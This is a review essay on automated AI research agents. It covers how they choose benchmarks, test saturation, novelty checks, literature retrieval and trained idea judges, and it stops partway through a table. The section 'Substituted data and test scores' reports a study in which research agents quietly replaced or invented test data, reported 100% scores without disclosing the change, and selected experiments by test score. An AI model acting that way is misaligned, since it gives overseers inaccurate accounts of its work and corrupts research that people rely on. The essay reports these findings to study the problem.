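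Li and colleagues' results also complicate the idea of a confidence cliff. Halfway through runs on 32 tasks, they erased an agent's memory, notes and code comments but kept its program. They then compared the next version it wrote with the one written by an agent that remembered everything. Memory raised the average score for six of the seven models, by 0.036 to 0.145. In a smaller number of runs, it preserved a false conclusion or kept the agent on a mediocre solution. So memory seems to help on average, at least over a few hours and when it includes both failures and successes.

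*Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026) reports a larger effect from adding an outer loop that rewrites the search procedure of a loop like Karpathy's. Some of the new procedures stopped the agent from returning to recent choices, and others divided its attempts according to what had worked. The full system lowered the loss by 0.045 (± 0.030), compared with 0.009 (± 0.002) for the inner loop alone. The new procedures seem to have worked by forcing the agent to try directions it otherwise avoided. The spread in the larger figure is wide. Because the goal stayed the same, the result is evidence that the search procedure affects scores.

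None of these experiments varies only the template, the metric or the time limit while keeping the model fixed and recording how ambitious the agent's ideas are. In their work on The AI Scientist, Lu and colleagues kept the grokking template and changed the model. From 51 ideas each, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 25 finished papers, GPT-4o 12 and DeepSeek Coder 32. These counts measure how many projects a model can finish. Measuring a template's effect on ideas would require comparing runs that use it with runs that use a different template or none.

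Such a comparison could use proposals alone, without running the experiments. One could give the same model the same seed papers, vary only whether the prompt includes starter code, a score to improve or a five-minute limit, and count how many proposals contain a new question. Tang and Yang's agents had no program to modify and no experiments to run, yet about nine in ten of their ideas kept a question from the seed papers. Some of the prompts asked for modest or simple projects, but the result still makes it unlikely that removing the starter code, score and time limit would be enough to make agents choose new questions.

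## The benchmarks and test sets agents choose

In a keep-if-better loop, people have already decided what to test ideas on, but an agent that plans its own experiments picks the datasets, and its choice can change which question the experiment answers. Suppose an agent wants to know whether compressing a language model damages the model's ability to follow a long argument. If it tests the model on short multiple-choice questions because it has a script for them, it answers a different question and may not notice.

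*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) describes a slower version, in which a hypothetical agent sets out to study the theoretical limits of reasoning in language models and drifts, by steps that each look sensible, to benchmarks for prompt engineering.

### Why agents use familiar datasets

A familiar dataset saves the agent work. The agent can download it without asking permission, it is often small enough for a short run, and published papers provide the scores to beat. It also appears in so many papers that a model can write most of the loading code from memory. With an unfamiliar dataset, the agent has to run the baselines itself. If there are five and each takes two hours, an agent with 12 hours has only two left to test its own idea.

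People also concentrate on a few datasets. In every field *DataFinder* (2023) examined, more than half of the papers that used a public dataset used at least one of the field's five most popular. Nearly half of the robotics papers used KITTI, a collection of driving recordings. On Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data, 82 of 24,065 datasets accounted for 80% of downloads in March 2023, according to *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024).

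Researchers sometimes keep using a popular dataset even when it doesn't suit the task. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that most studies of federated recommendation, where a system learns without collecting users' data in one place, use the MovieLens film ratings, which were not designed for that purpose. An agent that picks a popular dataset may therefore just be doing what researchers do.

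The scaffold can also influence which benchmarks an agent uses. Tang and colleagues stored common datasets on FARS's shared disks, and the agent looks for available models and datasets before it plans each experiment. The proposal has usually named its benchmarks by then, so the stored copies may affect the details of the experiment more than the choice of benchmark. Fujimura gave an agent 10 GiB of storage, too little for the standard ImageNet training images, and required public ground truth, which partly explains why satellite data kept recurring.

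Future agents may also practise on experiments that need little computing. *Scientist World* (2026) turns published papers into practice environments for research agents. Its pipeline started with 124,816 AI papers and kept the 21,354 that a language model rated highly and whose main contribution was improving a number. It then scored each paper for quality and for how easily an agent could reproduce it, favouring those that needed little computing, and used the geometric mean of the two scores to draw 1,000 papers. On a ten-point scale, a paper with 9 for quality and 1 for feasibility would get 3, while one with 5 for both would get 5. These rules are sensible for building 1,000 environments with limited computing, but an agent trained in them would rarely meet a question that takes a lot of computing to test or has no numerical score.

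### What saturation costs

Suppose a test has 1,000 items and the best existing system gets 97% right. Only 3 points, or 30 items, remain. The measured score also depends on which items happen to be in the test, and its standard error is

√(0.97 × 0.03 / 1,000) ≈ 0.54 points

The standard error of the difference between two independent systems with scores near 97% is √2 times as large, about 0.76 points. A gain must reach 1.96 × 0.76, or about 1.5 points, to be distinguishable from luck at the usual 95% level. A new method therefore has to remove about half of the remaining errors before anyone can tell that it works.

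| Baseline score | Points left | Smallest distinguishable gain | Share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 4.4 | 9% |
| 70% | 30 | 4.0 | 13% |
| 90% | 10 | 2.6 | 26% |
| 97% | 3 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 99% | 1 | 0.9 | 87% |

The random error shrinks as the baseline rises, but the room for improvement shrinks faster. Detecting a gain of half a point over a 97% baseline would take about 9,000 items. Mistakes in the answer key reduce the room further. If 10 of the 1,000 official answers are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores 99%. That leaves 2 points above the baseline, and the random error of 1.5 points is three quarters of that.

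An agent can do better by running both systems on the same items and saving every answer. Suppose the new method corrects 15 of the old system's errors and makes 5 new ones, for a gain of 1 point. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time, so the gain would be significant at the usual 5% level. But an agent that copies its baseline from a published table usually has only the total score and can't make this comparison.

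Saturation matters much less when an agent claims that performance has not dropped. For example, an agent that compresses a model can use a saturated test to check whether compression has hurt performance, because the score has plenty of room to fall.

A test can also be too small without being saturated. For AgentRxiv, Schmidgall and Moor chose MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, partly because it let them measure progress directly. The starting score of 70.2% left almost 30 points for improvement, but with 500 problems, two independent scores near 70% must differ by about 5.7 points for the difference to be statistically significant. The best method's gain of 8 points is larger than that. Intermediate methods scored 72.2%, 72.8% and 74.6%, and it is impossible to tell from the totals alone whether any of them was an improvement.

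### Toy datasets and favourable picks

Toy datasets are a different problem from saturated benchmarks, which may be large and realistic. A toy dataset is much simpler than the situation the paper makes claims about. Examples are the two-dimensional points the first AI Scientist used to test DualDiff, and the artificial shifts the tabular-data agent relied on in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment. A toy dataset may leave plenty of room for improvement, and a paper that uses one is sound if it limits its claim to what the dataset can show.

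Even a benchmark that is neither saturated nor a toy may mislead if the agent picked it because the result looked good, and a reader cannot see how it was chosen. Suppose an agent tests a worthless method on 20 independent benchmarks, each with a 2.5% chance of showing a significant gain by luck. The chance of at least one such gain is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. If the paper reports only that benchmark, its statistics will look correct. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) warns that AI agents make this kind of selective analysis much easier to do and harder to detect, though it studied choices in data analysis rather than choices of benchmark.

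### Twenty tests with hidden difficulty

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested whether agents prefer easy benchmarks. They invented a task in which a system must learn a hidden rule that accepts or rejects a row of coloured shapes, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red". They built 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, each with 1,000 test items. Because the datasets were new, an agent could not choose one because it was well known. The datasets had random five-letter names, and their order was shuffled for every run. An agent had to choose four. It saw only the names and, in half of the runs, the best existing score on each dataset, which was higher for easier datasets.

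The second version of the AI Scientist wrote 1,000 ideas under each condition. Only about a third of the ideas named their benchmarks, although the prompt asked for this.

| Difficulty of the chosen datasets | Best scores shown | Best scores hidden | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 47.1% | 18.0% | +29.1 |
| Moderate | 16.4% | 17.9% | −1.5 |
| Standard | 11.5% | 22.6% | −11.1 |
| Hard | 9.0% | 18.2% | −9.2 |
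| Extreme | 15.9% | 23.3% | −7.4 |

Without the scores, the system's choices were spread about evenly, as expected when the names carry no information, but with the scores, nearly half of its choices were easy datasets. It chose before running anything, so it was not picking benchmarks on which its own method had done well. If it aimed to beat the best existing score, these were poor choices, because the easy datasets left the least room for improvement. It may have treated a high score as a sign of a good benchmark.

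Agent Laboratory, by contrast, took the first four benchmarks on the list, whatever they were, in 82.4% of the runs in which it chose benchmarks. Removing the best scores from the prompt lowered this only to 79.6%. A random choice would be the first four about once in 4,845 runs. The agent seems not to have weighed the datasets at all, so its benchmarks would be easy only if easy ones came first on the list.

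Both results come from 2025 systems, and the AI Scientist used o3-mini to write its code. There was no human comparison, and a person given 20 meaningless names and a column of scores might choose no better, though they might well ask for more information first.

### Substituted data and test scores

In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues gave the agents one dataset of the same kind but secretly made 20% or 30% of the test answers wrong, so an honest system should score no more than about 80% or 70%. Each agent did 20 runs. In five of its runs, the AI Scientist used only part of the data or made up its own, despite having a script that loaded the full set, and it reported 100% in several of them. Agent Laboratory did this twice, and in one case it logged faster training as the reason. Neither of the two resulting papers disclosed the change.

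Luo and colleagues also examined how each system decides which experiment to report. They ranked five experiments from each of 20 projects from best to worst, then reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. Sound practice is to choose by validation results and use the test set once, at the end. The AI Scientist never picked the lowest-ranked experiment before the reversal, but picked it in 49% of trials afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. If an agent's experiments use different benchmarks, selecting among them this way could leave it with a favourable benchmark without any intent to cheat, though they did not test that case.

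One study tested whether reviewers could catch poor benchmark choices by having Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 200 projects, half of which had the problem. The model was right 57.5% of the time from the paper alone, a little better than guessing, and 72.5% with the logs and code. Across all four problems in the study, including training on test data and misusing metrics, the logs and code raised accuracy from 51.4% to 74.0%.

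The improvement for benchmark choice was the smallest of the four, perhaps because a paper has to name its benchmarks. Even with the logs, the model flagged 42% of the projects whose choices were sound. If one paper in ten had a poorly chosen benchmark, fewer than one in five of the model's warnings would be right. Logs are much better evidence than the paper, but a person would still have to check each warning.

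### What AI-written papers use

There seems to be no published count of the test sets that agents choose across a large collection of AI-written papers. Oh and colleagues assembled 390 papers, 143 from FARS and 247 from Agents4Science, but their six measures cover other things, such as repetition and unsupported claims. Pal and Mueller tallied reviewers' complaints about FARS papers, not the datasets the papers used. Someone could count the datasets in the 143 FARS papers fairly easily, since their code is public and each has a matching human paper. It would be useful to compare how often the AI and human papers rely on their field's five most popular datasets.

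The evidence so far consists of individual cases. In the first AI Scientist, from 2024, people supplied the data for the language-modelling template, which was the works of Shakespeare and two extracts from Wikipedia. The datasets that Lu and colleagues name for the version without templates include photographs of crop pests, CelebA's celebrity faces, and Waterbirds, a standard test of whether an image classifier relies on the background. These are public datasets that suit short experiments, but they aren't all toy datasets, and the list is too short to show a preference.

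The closest thing to a count of these choices covers training data. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had agents search Hugging Face for data to improve small language models in mathematics, code, science, medicine and finance. The overlap between two selections, measured as the number of datasets in both divided by the number in either, was 0.24 for two runs of the same agent and 0.07 for different agents. If each selection had 20 datasets, two runs of the same agent would share about eight, and different agents would share two or three.

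The three agents, built on Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash, each had their own habits and did not all choose the same few datasets. This is some evidence against a universal preference for the most famous data. It may not hold for test sets, where an agent has more reason to use what everyone else uses. In this study the researchers, not the agents, chose the test sets, and they used familiar ones such as MATH-500 and GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

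### Small tests as a first check

Agents have good reason to start with a small standard test. Suppose an agent has 20 ideas that each take one hour to try on a small dataset and 50 hours on a large one. Trying them all on the large dataset takes 1,000 hours, while trying them all on the small one and only the best three on the large one takes 170. Readers can also compare results on a standard test with earlier work, whereas a result on a new dataset shows little until someone has run the older methods on it.

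This works only if the small test ranks the ideas roughly as the large one would. In Safdar and Saadeldin's experiments, mixup hurt accuracy on CIFAR-10 but helped on CIFAR-100, so a first stage that used CIFAR-10 would have dropped it. A saturated test is a poor filter even when it resembles the larger one, because most differences between the 20 ideas would be smaller than the random error.

The saving also depends on the agent running the large test afterwards. Reviewers' complaints about FARS's narrow experiments suggest that it often stopped too early. Schmidgall and Moor did test the best prompting method from MATH-500 on three other benchmarks, including one of medical questions, and with five language models. They report an average improvement of 3.3%. That is much less than the 11.4% relative gain on MATH-500, where the agents had developed the method, but it is better evidence that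 the method works.

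## Novelty checks, literature search and instructions to be ambitious

A developer can filter out ideas that already exist, give the model more literature, or tell it to be more ambitious, all without changing the model, its budget or its tests. Most research agents already use all three remedies in some form, so many of the small steps in the earlier studies were taken with them in place. Better versions might still help.

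### Inside a novelty check

In the typical novelty check that Gupta and Pruthi describe, a language model extracts keywords from the idea, searches Semantic Scholar for them, and compares the idea with each paper returned. Some agents repeat the cycle with new queries until the model decides whether the idea is novel or runs out of rounds.

*Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation* (2025) includes a prompt for the last step. The model gets the titles and abstracts of the ten papers most relevant to the idea, with the instruction "Be a harsh critic for novelty". The model should call the idea novel if, after enough searching, it has found no paper that overlaps significantly. Even with a harsh critic, a failed search therefore counts in the idea's favour, as it did in Beel and colleagues' test.

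An agent searches for a method using its own name for it, so repeating the search helps less than it seems to. If each of ten queries had an independent 30% chance of returning the older paper, the chance of missing it every time would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. But if all ten queries use the same vocabulary and the first misses the paper, the others probably will too.

Even when the search returns the right paper, the abstract may not describe the method. If the abstract mentions "a simple reweighting scheme" and the formula for the weights appears only in the body, a model that reads only the abstract cannot detect that a new proposal uses the same formula. The same model often writes the idea, the queries and the verdict. If it lacks the term statisticians use for a technique, it will neither search for their papers nor recognize the connection when the search returns one of them.

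Better instructions can reduce some of these problems. The judging prompt in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* tells the model to search for the central question and for close technical synonyms of the method, and to limit its confidence when it finds few relevant papers. According to the study, missed papers can still make ideas look more novel than they are. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025) treats search and judgement as separate problems. Its system first narrows hundreds of millions of papers to the most relevant ones, then compares the idea with each, using examples experts have labelled novel or not novel.

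### Grading novelty with the papers supplied

In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) tested whether models could judge novelty without having to search for related papers. They collected 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023 and converted the reviewers' novelty ratings to a scale from 1 (everything already exists) to 5 (highly innovative). Each model received an idea and the abstracts of works the submission cited (about 25 on average), and had to predict the score.

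None of the seven models correctly identified any of the 15 test ideas with a score of 1. They mostly answered 3 or 4. Their written reasons covered most of the reviewers' points, so they could often list what was old and new in an idea but still score it inaccurately. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* later ran GPT-5.6 models on the same 277 test ideas. The table compares some of the results with those of a judge that always answers 3, whose results can be calculated from the number of ideas at each score.

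| Judge | Exact matches | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers 3 | 31.4% | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 32.1% | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, medium reasoning | 33.6% | 0.88 |

Even the newer models were hardly better than the constant answer on these two measures. They ranked the ideas slightly better than chance, with rank correlations of about 0.17 to 0.21.

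The labels may explain part of this. Schopf and Färber averaged the reviewers' ratings and divided the averages into five bins, so a score of 1 may mean a dull paper rather than a copy of an existing one. A model that found something new in such a paper may have been right. The result doesn't conflict with the finding that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected all 380 disguised copies when the originals were in the pool, because recognising a copy is easier than grading how far an idea goes beyond earlier work.

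A check for earlier work removes copies, but an agent can still choose a small step beyond a published paper. Suppose there are 40 known ways to shrink a model and 25 kinds of model, and researchers have published 300 of the 1,000 combinations. The other 700 would pass a check that looks only for the same idea in an earlier paper. An agent that revises its idea after each rejection may also learn to change it just enough to pass.

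*Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* uses a prompt stating that a new dataset, a larger model or a plain combination of known parts is normally not enough for meaningful novelty. It is less certain that models can apply this rule. Three model judges from different companies agreed fairly well on how novel 750 ideas were relative to the supplied papers (a weighted kappa of 0.61 to 0.72). This is weak evidence that they were right, because one of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with the ICLR reviewers. Its scores matched the average of three doctoral students much better (0.68), but on just 20 ideas.

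### Adding a similarity score

Another approach reduces the model's influence on the verdict. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LigBench*, a benchmark for research ideas, combine a model's estimate of novelty with a measure of how similar the idea is to existing papers. The model first rates the idea from 0 to 5. The system then retrieves related papers from Semantic Scholar and calculates the cosine similarity between the idea's embedding and each paper's. It combines these as follows:

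*s* = 0.6 × highest similarity + 0.4 × average similarity

similarity score = 5 × (1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−12 × (*s* − 0.72))))

novelty = 0.7 × similarity score + 0.3 × model's estimate

The highest similarity gets extra weight because one near-identical paper is enough to make an idea old. An *s* of 0.72 gives a similarity score of 2.5, and the score falls as similarity rises. Here are three invented cases:

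| Case | Similarities | *s* | Similarity score | Model's estimate | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search finds the closest paper | 0.84, 0.70, 0.66, 0.60 | 0.784 | 1.58 | 4 | 2.31 |
| Search misses that paper | 0.70, 0.66, 0.60 | 0.681 | 3.07 | 4 | 3.35 |
| Odd idea, unlike anything retrieved | 0.50, 0.42, 0.38 | 0.473 | 4.75 | 2 | 3.93 |

In the first case, the formula corrects the model's overly high rating. In the second, the same idea gains a full point because the search missed one paper, so fusion doesn't solve the search problem. The odd idea gets the highest score although the model rated its novelty low.

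The formula is also sensitive to wording. Near the middle of the curve, a change of 0.05 in *s* changes the final score by about half a point. That is more than the difference Wang and colleagues found when they scored 50 papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference, where accepted papers averaged 2.63 for novelty and rejected ones 2.23.

They chose the weight of 0.7 because it gave the best correlation with human novelty judgements, 0.724. The model's estimate alone reached 0.651 and similarity alone 0.698, so most of the gain over the model's estimate came from using similarity at all. Their tables don't include the number of ideas people judged. The result for similarity is hard to reconcile with *Navigating Ideation Space*, in which the distance to the nearest earlier paper correlated only weakly with experts' scores.

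### What the prompts already ask for

If filtering mainly removes copies, developers could instead ask the model for bolder ideas. The frameworks Tang and Yang tested already do this, but their prompts also contain instructions that work against ambition.

| Framework | Request for novelty | Instruction in the other direction |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | "Be very creative and think out of the box" | "Stick to the spirit of the original idea unless there are glaring issues" |
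| ResearchAgent | "promising, new, and key scientific problems" | Keep the target paper as "the focal point" |
| Agent Laboratory | "very innovative and unlike anything seen before" | "a very simple experiment" |
| Co-Scientist | "specific, testable, non-obvious research hypotheses" | Rank by feasibility and testability as well as novelty |

The AI Scientist's instruction to stick to the original idea appears in its rounds of self-criticism. These rounds can refine an idea, but they discourage the agent from replacing a sound but dull question with a better one. Tang and Yang also count Agent Laboratory's "Make sure your new output is very different" as a request for novelty. In the full prompt, that sentence follows a reminder of the agent's previous command, so it seems meant to stop the agent from repeating itself.

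The small share of new questions in Tang and Yang's data shows that adding an adjective such as "innovative" to a prompt that also asks for simple, feasible work isn't enough to produce many new questions. It doesn't show that requests for ambition have no effect, because the prompts ask for both ambition and feasibility. ResearchAgent's prompt asks for an original research problem, but one that builds on the papers supplied. The other three prompts ask for novel or non-obvious ideas without saying that the question itself must be new, so a model can satisfy them with a new method.

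Safdar and Saadeldin suggest requiring every *k*-th hypothesis to introduce a mechanism the agent has not tried before, whatever the agent thinks of its chance of success. With *k* = 5, an agent running a hundred experiments would have to make twenty such attempts. A program could check whether the agent had followed this rule more easily than whether it had followed an instruction to "be creative", though the rule wouldn't ensure that the ideas were good. Safdar and Saadeldin offer the rule as a hypothesis from a single run and haven't tested it.

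### Five frameworks, with and without search

Tang and Yang's comparison of frameworks looks like a test of literature search, since they report that every framework except zero-shot could search. The table shows how far the AI ideas fell short of human papers on each measure, so smaller numbers are better.

| Framework | Distance from seeds | Breadth | Next-year keywords | Estimated impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
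| Zero-shot (no search) | 0.144 | 0.053 | 0.046 | 0.069 |
| ResearchAgent | 0.096 | 0.029 | 0.102 | 0.065 |
| AI Scientist | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.032 | 0.081 |
| Co-Scientist | 0.082 | 0.036 | 0.093 | 0.068 |
| Agent Laboratory | 0.027 | 0.058 | 0.127 | 0.081 |

The distance gap is 0.144 without search and 0.027 to 0.096 with it. But three of the four frameworks with search have a larger keyword gap than zero-shot, and the gaps in estimated impact hardly differ. Tang and Yang conclude that search helps agents move beyond the seed papers but doesn't fundamentally change how they explore.

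However, the frameworks differ in much more than search. Zero-shot makes a single call, for example, while Co-Scientist runs a tournament, and any of these differences could move an idea away from the seeds. The prompts that Tang and Yang print for ResearchAgent and Agent Laboratory contain no search command. If neither agent searched while forming its idea, search can't explain the smallest distance gap among the frameworks.

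Another possible explanation is Agent Laboratory's prompt, which includes a question about which machine-learning models and datasets the plan will use, whatever the field. A plan about pancreatic cancer that includes a neural network will probably lie further from five medical papers than one that doesn't. This would also explain why Agent Laboratory's ideas were the furthest from their seeds but the least spread out, since they would all have moved in the same direction. Tang and Yang didn't test this. A clean test would be to run the AI Scientist twice on the same seeds, once with its search command and once without.

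In *LigBench*, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 generate 110 ideas by direct prompting and 110 through each of two frameworks that draw on the literature, Chain of Ideas and SciPIP. The ideas averaged 2.53 for novelty with direct prompting, 2.47 with Chain of Ideas and 2.27 with SciPIP. The frameworks added no novelty by this measure, though it is a little unfair to them because ideas built on retrieved papers tend to resemble those papers.

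### Changing only the papers

*Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* comes much closer to a clean test. It gave models the same instructions with either a topic alone or the topic plus the titles and abstracts of eight papers. It used five strategies for choosing the papers, including taking the most relevant, the most cited, and a core paper with its references. For each topic and strategy, a model wrote five ideas from each of ten sets of papers. The table covers the 2025 models.

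| Measure | Topic alone | With eight papers |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of ideas from the same papers | Baseline | 5.6% to 17.9% lower |
| Diversity of all 50 ideas | Baseline | 10.2% to 18.1% higher for four strategies, 0.8% lower for the fifth |
| Feasibility (1–10) | 6.06 | 5.47 to 5.84 |
| Significance (1–10) | 7.05 | 7.13 to 7.29 |
| Overall quality (1–10) | 5.83 | 5.72 to 5.91 |

Literature therefore narrows the ideas that come from one reading list and widens the range across different lists. The study measured each paper's influence by removing papers one at a time and recording how much the model's predictions for the finished idea changed. For 79.3% of ideas, only one or two of the eight papers had the greatest influence on the motivation, core idea, approach and validation plan. The order of the list also mattered. After shuffling, the first paper still accounted for 21.7% to 34.5%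 of the influence, compared with an equal share of 12.5%. An agent whose search tool always lists the most popular paper first may keep building on that paper.

The effect extends to the choice of question. With the core-paper strategy, the average embedding distance between the motivations of two ideas was 0.274 when the ideas came from the same papers and 0.369 across all sets. This is consistent with models taking their question from what they have just read. If they do, whoever picks the papers largely picks the problem, and running the agent again on the same papers will mostly produce more methods for that problem. But the study didn't count how many ideas addressed a question absent from the papers, and embedding distance is a rough substitute for that count.

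The benefit may also be shrinking. For the 2026 versions of the same four model families, ideas written from the topic alone were more varied than before, and the average effect of literature on diversity changed from +0.015 to −0.015. Letting the 2026 models reason before answering didn't remove the need to vary the papers, since it raised average quality from 5.71 to 6.04 but slightly lowered diversity, from 0.424 to 0.413.

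### Asking for several answers at once

A developer can also change how many ideas the model writes per request. Separate calls tend to return the same likely idea. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025) compared separate calls with asking for several answers in one pass, and with asking for answers one at a time while showing the model its earlier ones. For the same budget, both alternatives gave more varied answers of comparable quality.

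Verbalized sampling prompts the model to write several answers, state a probability for each, and pick from the unlikely ones. In the invented literature where 5% of papers ask a new question, this should favour the types of paper that a low temperature suppresses. But the stated probabilities are the model's own estimates, and they may not match how often it would actually give each answer.

*Creative Priming* (2026) tested verbalized sampling on creative tasks with four models. An AI judge scored GPT-5.4's answers 85.2 with verbalized sampling and 89.7 without it, and the smaller GPT-5-nano's answers 83.2 and 90.6. The paper's own method, in which a separate model writes prompts to steer the answer, gave less variety than verbalized sampling but scored higher with the judge than plain prompting for all four models. Using both methods together gave the best results on every measure that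 combined quality with variety.

These were not research ideas. A judge that prefers familiar answers may give low scores to the unusual ones a developer wants. Such prompts may also work less well when the context includes literature. *DIVERGE* (2026), which studies open-ended questions that require search, reports that simply combining diversity prompts with retrieved documents gave unsatisfactory results. This fits the finding that retrieved papers narrow the ideas generated from them.

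### Novelty against feasibility

All these remedies can score well on a novelty measure by producing worse ideas. In the *LigBench* calculation, the odd idea scored 3.93 because nothing resembled it. Often nobody has combined two things because the combination is useless. A filter that keeps the least similar of 100 ideas will also select such combinations along with any real discoveries, because it can't separate them by similarity alone.

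Feasibility often falls as well. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, every retrieval strategy lowered feasibility and raised significance. On reinforcement learning, all five strategies made the ideas more diverse and lowered feasibility by 0.80 to 1.25 points. The drop in feasibility is more believable than the gain in significance because it is larger and because judges from three companies agreed more on feasibility (a consistency of 0.62) than on significance (0.48). However, language models scored both by reading proposals, and nobody ran the experiments. The judge's overall quality scores also had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with human ratings.

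The trade-off does not always hold. Supplying the most-cited papers gave the highest quality and the highest novelty relative to those papers. Reasoning raised feasibility by 0.15 and novelty relative to the supplied papers by 0.21, but novelty against the wider literature did not rise in the two topics where the study checked it.

Lower feasibility is also not always a loss. The invented ambitious project was the better choice with a 5% chance of success, but a judge would rightly give it a low feasibility score. A developer who adds novelty and feasibility scores together will tend to reject it. Excluding only the ideas that the agent cannot run, not those that are unlikely to work, and ranking the rest by importance would avoid that. Fujimura's agent followed a similar procedure that left feasibility out of the total score, but its final choices were still modest computations on public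 data.

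## Trained judges, human direction and changes to the search

With novelty filters and bolder prompts, a general-purpose model usually still judges the ideas. Developers can instead train a separate judge on experts' ratings, let a person set the direction, or change how the agent moves from one idea to the next.

### How 6,749 scientists rated machine-written hypotheses

The study by Evans and his colleagues provides many such ratings. They collected 121,640 preprints from biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, all posted after 2023. A model extracted the scientific puzzle, its context and the authors' hypotheses from each preprint. Another 26 models then proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and context alone. Each author received five clearly different proposals based on their own paper and rated them for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and how willing they would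 be to adopt them.

6,749 scientists returned 25,139 usable sets of ratings. They resembled non-respondents on every characteristic the researchers could observe, though people who answer such an email may be more curious about AI. The models were given the puzzle, so the ratings cover answers to a given question, not the choice of question.

Evans and his colleagues used a two- or three-dimensional map to compare the ideas of models with and without a reasoning stage. Such a map distorts distances, but similarity scores for pairs of ideas, which don't depend on the map, also show that the reasoning models' ideas vary more. The researchers couldn't draw a firm conclusion about whether reasoning models' ideas vary as much as people's.

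Every model also proposed fewer null hypotheses than people did. A null hypothesis claims that one thing has no effect on another or is unrelated to it. People seldom propose them either, and even the two systems that searched the web rarely did. Evans and his colleagues trace this to the shortage of null results in the published literature. Some null hypotheses are trivial, but others are ambitious. Whether a widely used drug works at all may matter more than how to improve it slightly, and an agent that rarely considers whether the drug works will mostly choose to study small improvements.

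The scientists themselves preferred safe ideas. The researchers modelled willingness to adopt an idea as a weighted sum of its other ratings. Each extra point for probability was associated with 0.31 more points of willingness, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. An idea rated 8 for probability and 4 for novelty would therefore score about 0.8 points higher for willingness than an idea with those two ratings reversed.

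Evans and his colleagues interpret this as risk aversion. The pattern was strongest in biology and medicine, where they think failed experiments make risky ideas expensive. But the scientists did not rate how valuable each idea would be if it were true. A risk-neutral scientist who thinks two ideas are equally valuable will also choose the one more likely to be true, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the scientists were more cautious than they should have been.

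### Judges that rate everything slightly above average

The researchers also had three models rate the hypotheses on the same scales: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1, and a version of o4-mini that searches the web. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any scale, so each model accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The models rated most hypotheses a little above the middle of the scale. Encouraging them to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points on a nine-point scale.

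Web search and personas helped only a little. The model that searched the web agreed best with the scientists. Giving a model a persona, by showing it a particular scientist's own ideas and telling it to judge as that scientist, helped in most settings but made no significant difference for the searching model. The persona made that model's novelty ratings less accurate when it and the papers the model found gave conflicting evidence about what was new.

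An agent that uses such a judge to choose among its ideas will get nearly the same score for a bold idea as for a dull one, so small differences in wording may decide which one it pursues.

*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports better agreement. Its originality judge, GPT-5.1, agreed with human annotators on about 72% of comparisons, and another model that predicted citations agreed on 77%. Each comparison set a model's proposal against the idea of a published paper, and those probably differ more than two machine-written answers to one puzzle. With only about 60 comparisons per judge, the true rates could be 10 points higher or lower. A judge could also reach 72% by always choosing the published idea, if annotators preferred that idea 72% of the time.

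Another approach is to measure the probability a model assigns to a hypothesis instead of asking the model to judge it. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) reports that this ranked hypotheses at least as well as asking a much larger model. However, the correct answers were hypotheses that scientists had already published, so the score may partly reflect how familiar the text was. Such a judge could favour the typical paper, which is the bias a separate judge is supposed to correct.

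### Would a trained judge inherit its raters' caution?

Evans and his colleagues then trained a judge on the scientists' ratings, starting from the model Qwen3-14B. They used pairs of ideas that the same scientist had rated. The judge gives each idea a score *r*, and the training assumes that

probability that the scientist prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*_B − *r*_A))

If A's score is 1 point higher, the scientist should prefer A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to fit the scientist's preferences as closely as possible, and an extra term pushes the scores further apart when the scientist's ratings were further apart. The researchers trained judges this way for novelty, feasibility and probability. The table shows how often each judge picked the idea that the scientist had rated higher, using pairs left out of training.

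| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biologists' ratings | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained on social scientists' ratings | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, the best existing reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini with web search | 43% | 41% | 55% |

Evans and his colleagues estimated from 26,731 conference submissions that two human reviewers agree 61% of the time about which of two papers is better. The trained judges do better than that, but they predict how one person ranked two short ideas, while the 61% figure measures agreement between two people about whole papers.

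The judge did not learn the scientists' ratings of how willing they were to adopt an idea, which show their caution most clearly. It scores probability, feasibility and novelty separately, so whoever builds the agent decides how much each should count. Suppose a safe idea scores 7, 8 and 3, and a bold idea scores 3, 5 and 8. The safe idea has the higher total if the three scores count equally, but the bold idea does if novelty counts double.

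| Weights for probability, feasibility and novelty | Safe idea | Bold idea |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31, 0.13 and 0.12, as in the scientists' own decisions | 3.57 | 2.54 |
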